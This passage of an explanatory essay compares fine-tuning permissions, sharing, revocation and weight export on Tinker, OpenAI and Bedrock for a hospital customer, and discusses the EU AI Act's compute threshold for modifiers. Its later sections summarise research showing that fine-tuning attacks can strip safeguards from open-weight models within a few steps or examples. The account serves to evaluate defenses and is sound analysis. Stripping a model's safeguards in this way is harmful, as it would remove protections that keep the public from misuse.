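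Thinking Machines' documents also conflict on sharing. *Data Model & Permissions* rules out sharing a single saved model or making a project public, but *RestClient* lists an operation that publishes a single saved model to everyone. Only the owner of the training run, who could be the contractor in the hospital's case, can use it. The hospital should find out which document is right before relying on either.

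OpenAI offers finer control over sharing. According to OpenAI's *Checkpoints*, an organization's owner can use an administrator key to share one saved version of a model with chosen projects, list every project that has access, and revoke any project's access. This access control list makes it easy for the owner to see who has access, but each permission covers a whole project and can't go to an outside organization.

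Bedrock comes closest to the hospital's data clause. Each training job runs under a service role, a set of rights the customer lends to Bedrock. AWS's *Model customization access and security* describes how to limit the role to named storage locations for the training data and the results. Tinker has no counterpart, because users send the training data from their own machines with each call. AWS also lets customers restrict the role to requests from their own account or to particular jobs, so that Bedrock doesn't become a confused deputy. But this protection is optional, and fail-safe defaults would require it to be on from the start.

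Bedrock encrypts every tuned model. By default AWS owns the key, and the customer can't manage it or audit its use. If the hospital supplies its own key, it can separate permission to train the model from permission to use it. A role needs four rights over the key to train the model, but only the right to decrypt if it just uses the model.

Bedrock's own access to the hospital's key works much like attenuation. Bedrock holds one long-lived grant for the key and creates weaker, temporary ones for tasks such as copying a model. The temporary grants don't include the right to create further grants, and they end when the task does. If the hospital revokes Bedrock's access to the key, Bedrock can no longer open the model for anyone.

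Copies complicate revocation on Bedrock, as they do on Tinker. An account that receives a shared model has to copy it before using it and can encrypt the copy with its own key. AWS's *Revoke access to a shared model* explains how to delete the share but does not mention copies, so the hospital should not assume that revoking a share disables existing copies.

### Would the grants be too fine to manage?

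Critics of fine-grained rights can point to AWS. AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to share models* lists 11 separate actions in two policies as the minimal rights for sharing a model, and AWS offers broader ready-made policies that can replace both. A busy administrator will probably choose the broader policies, much as most Java developers who turned on the Security Manager granted every permission.

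Writing the hospital's grant requires less specialist knowledge. Staff know which folder holds the approved notes, which software needs the endpoint and when the contract ends. The provider can fill in the rest from a template. If 50 departments each needed a grant with seven clauses, they would have to set 350 clauses, or 150 if the template covered four of the seven.

This answer doesn't extend to rights over individual layers. Nobody at the hospital could say which layers its note format needs, and experiments with frozen layers suggest that even limiting training to those layers would give little protection against a deliberate attacker. A provider may still use such limits as an extra precaution, but it should set them itself.

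### Would the model learn less?

Most of the clauses don't affect how well the model learns. For example, an adapter trained on the approved folder is the same whether or not the contractor can export it. Only the limits on adapter size, loss function and budget can make the model worse at its task.

Allowing only LoRA probably makes little difference when teaching a model a note format. Thinking Machines offers only LoRA on Tinker and believes that it performs as well as full fine-tuning in many important uses, though the company has an interest in that conclusion. The fixed loss function is a more serious restriction, because it rules out reinforcement learning. A hospital that wanted to reward correct diagnoses would need a wider grant and should expect more testing in return.

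Limits meant to guarantee behavior can reduce a model's performance much more, as happened in mathematics with Entesari and Fazlyab's smallest model. If the hospital had to accept a similar loss, it might reasonably stop using the service.

### Is prompting enough?

The strongest argument against fine-grained training rights is that most customers may not need to train at all. Tessl argues that newer models have reduced the need for fine-tuning. Customers may also have to give up a newer model to tune an older one. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer noted that OpenAI allowed supervised tuning only of GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement tuning only of o4-mini.

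Least privilege supports this objection. If a prompt with three sample notes produces the right format, the hospital doesn't need permission to change any weights. Prompting also creates no adapter to test or remove. The provider should therefore ask customers to try prompting first.

Tuning still has some advantages. Three sample notes add about 1,500 tokens to every request. At 1,000 notes a day, the hospital would send 3 million extra tokens every two days, as many as one full training run uses. Some formats also have too many exceptions to fit in a few examples. In a 2025 report to businesses, quoted by Tessl, OpenAI compared an ordinary model to a store-bought suit and fine-tuning to having the suit tailored.

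Prompting doesn't remove the need for rules about data either. Thinking Machines' *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026), which cover a service separate from Tinker, forbid customers from fine-tuning the company's models or obtaining their weights. They also forbid sending health information, so the hospital could not use that service for its notes, however good the prompt.

### When the customer has the weights

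Every check in the hospital's grant runs on the provider's server, so once the full weights are exported, the provider can no longer enforce any clause, including the expiry date.

Tinker lets users download their tuned models and can encrypt the files so that only chosen recipients can open them. Encryption protects the files in transit, but a recipient who has decrypted them faces no technical limits on their use. An expiry date on Tinker's saved copy has no effect on the downloaded copy.

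Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, the provider has to rely on contracts. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the weights the company makes available, including modified versions. It bans uses such as helping to make biological weapons and forbids users to remove protective measures from the model. If the company finds out that someone has broken these terms, it can take legal action, but it cannot stop the model from running.

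The provider of a closed model could safely offer a narrower export by letting the hospital download only its adapter. The hospital could not run the model, because it would still lack the original weights. The provider would have to refuse any adapter that its own server had not trained, or test uploaded adapters as new ones. Otherwise a customer could download the adapter, edit it freely and upload it again.

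Tinker's models have open weights, so anyone Tinker turned away could download the same base model and train it elsewhere. A grant's limits on training therefore do little to protect the public, but its limits on who can reach the hospital's data and tuned model still protect the hospital.

Developers of open-weight models therefore want protection inside the weights. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards hard to remove through later fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for this, cites earlier work that found these defenses much weaker than claimed. Papers on the defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but attacks by other researchers suggest that the best methods last only several hundred.

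Several hundred steps is an improvement on the five that were enough for Llama-2. But the hospital's ordinary 750-step run is probably longer, so an attacker would need no unusual resources. *TamperBench* compares 21 open-weight models under nine attacks, which should make future claims easier to check. Researchers are still developing methods, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), but so far tamper resistance does not replace a provider's control of the weights.

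### A legal limit on the amount of training

European law also has to distinguish small changes to a model from large ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting it and summarizing its training data. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) address when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. In principle, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, which means risk to society on a large scale. As an indicative test, the Commission uses the amount of computation:

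training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

The hospital is far below the threshold. Suppose the developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens. For the same model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the hospital would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, or 1.7 million of its three-pass runs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

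The threshold would fail as a limit on harm for the same reason as Linux's limit on the length of eBPF programs, which is that something small can still do harm. Ten harmful examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusal. But the Commission was mainly deciding who has to do the paperwork, and it would be excessive to impose full duties on every small customer. It describes the threshold as forward-looking and may change it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

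Under a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission decides case by case whether the original provider or the customer modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor. On a service without weight export, the host keeps that control, which suggests that it is the modifier. If so, the tuned version is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the lifecycle. The host might then have to include the hospital's adapter in its risk assessment, however little computation the training used.
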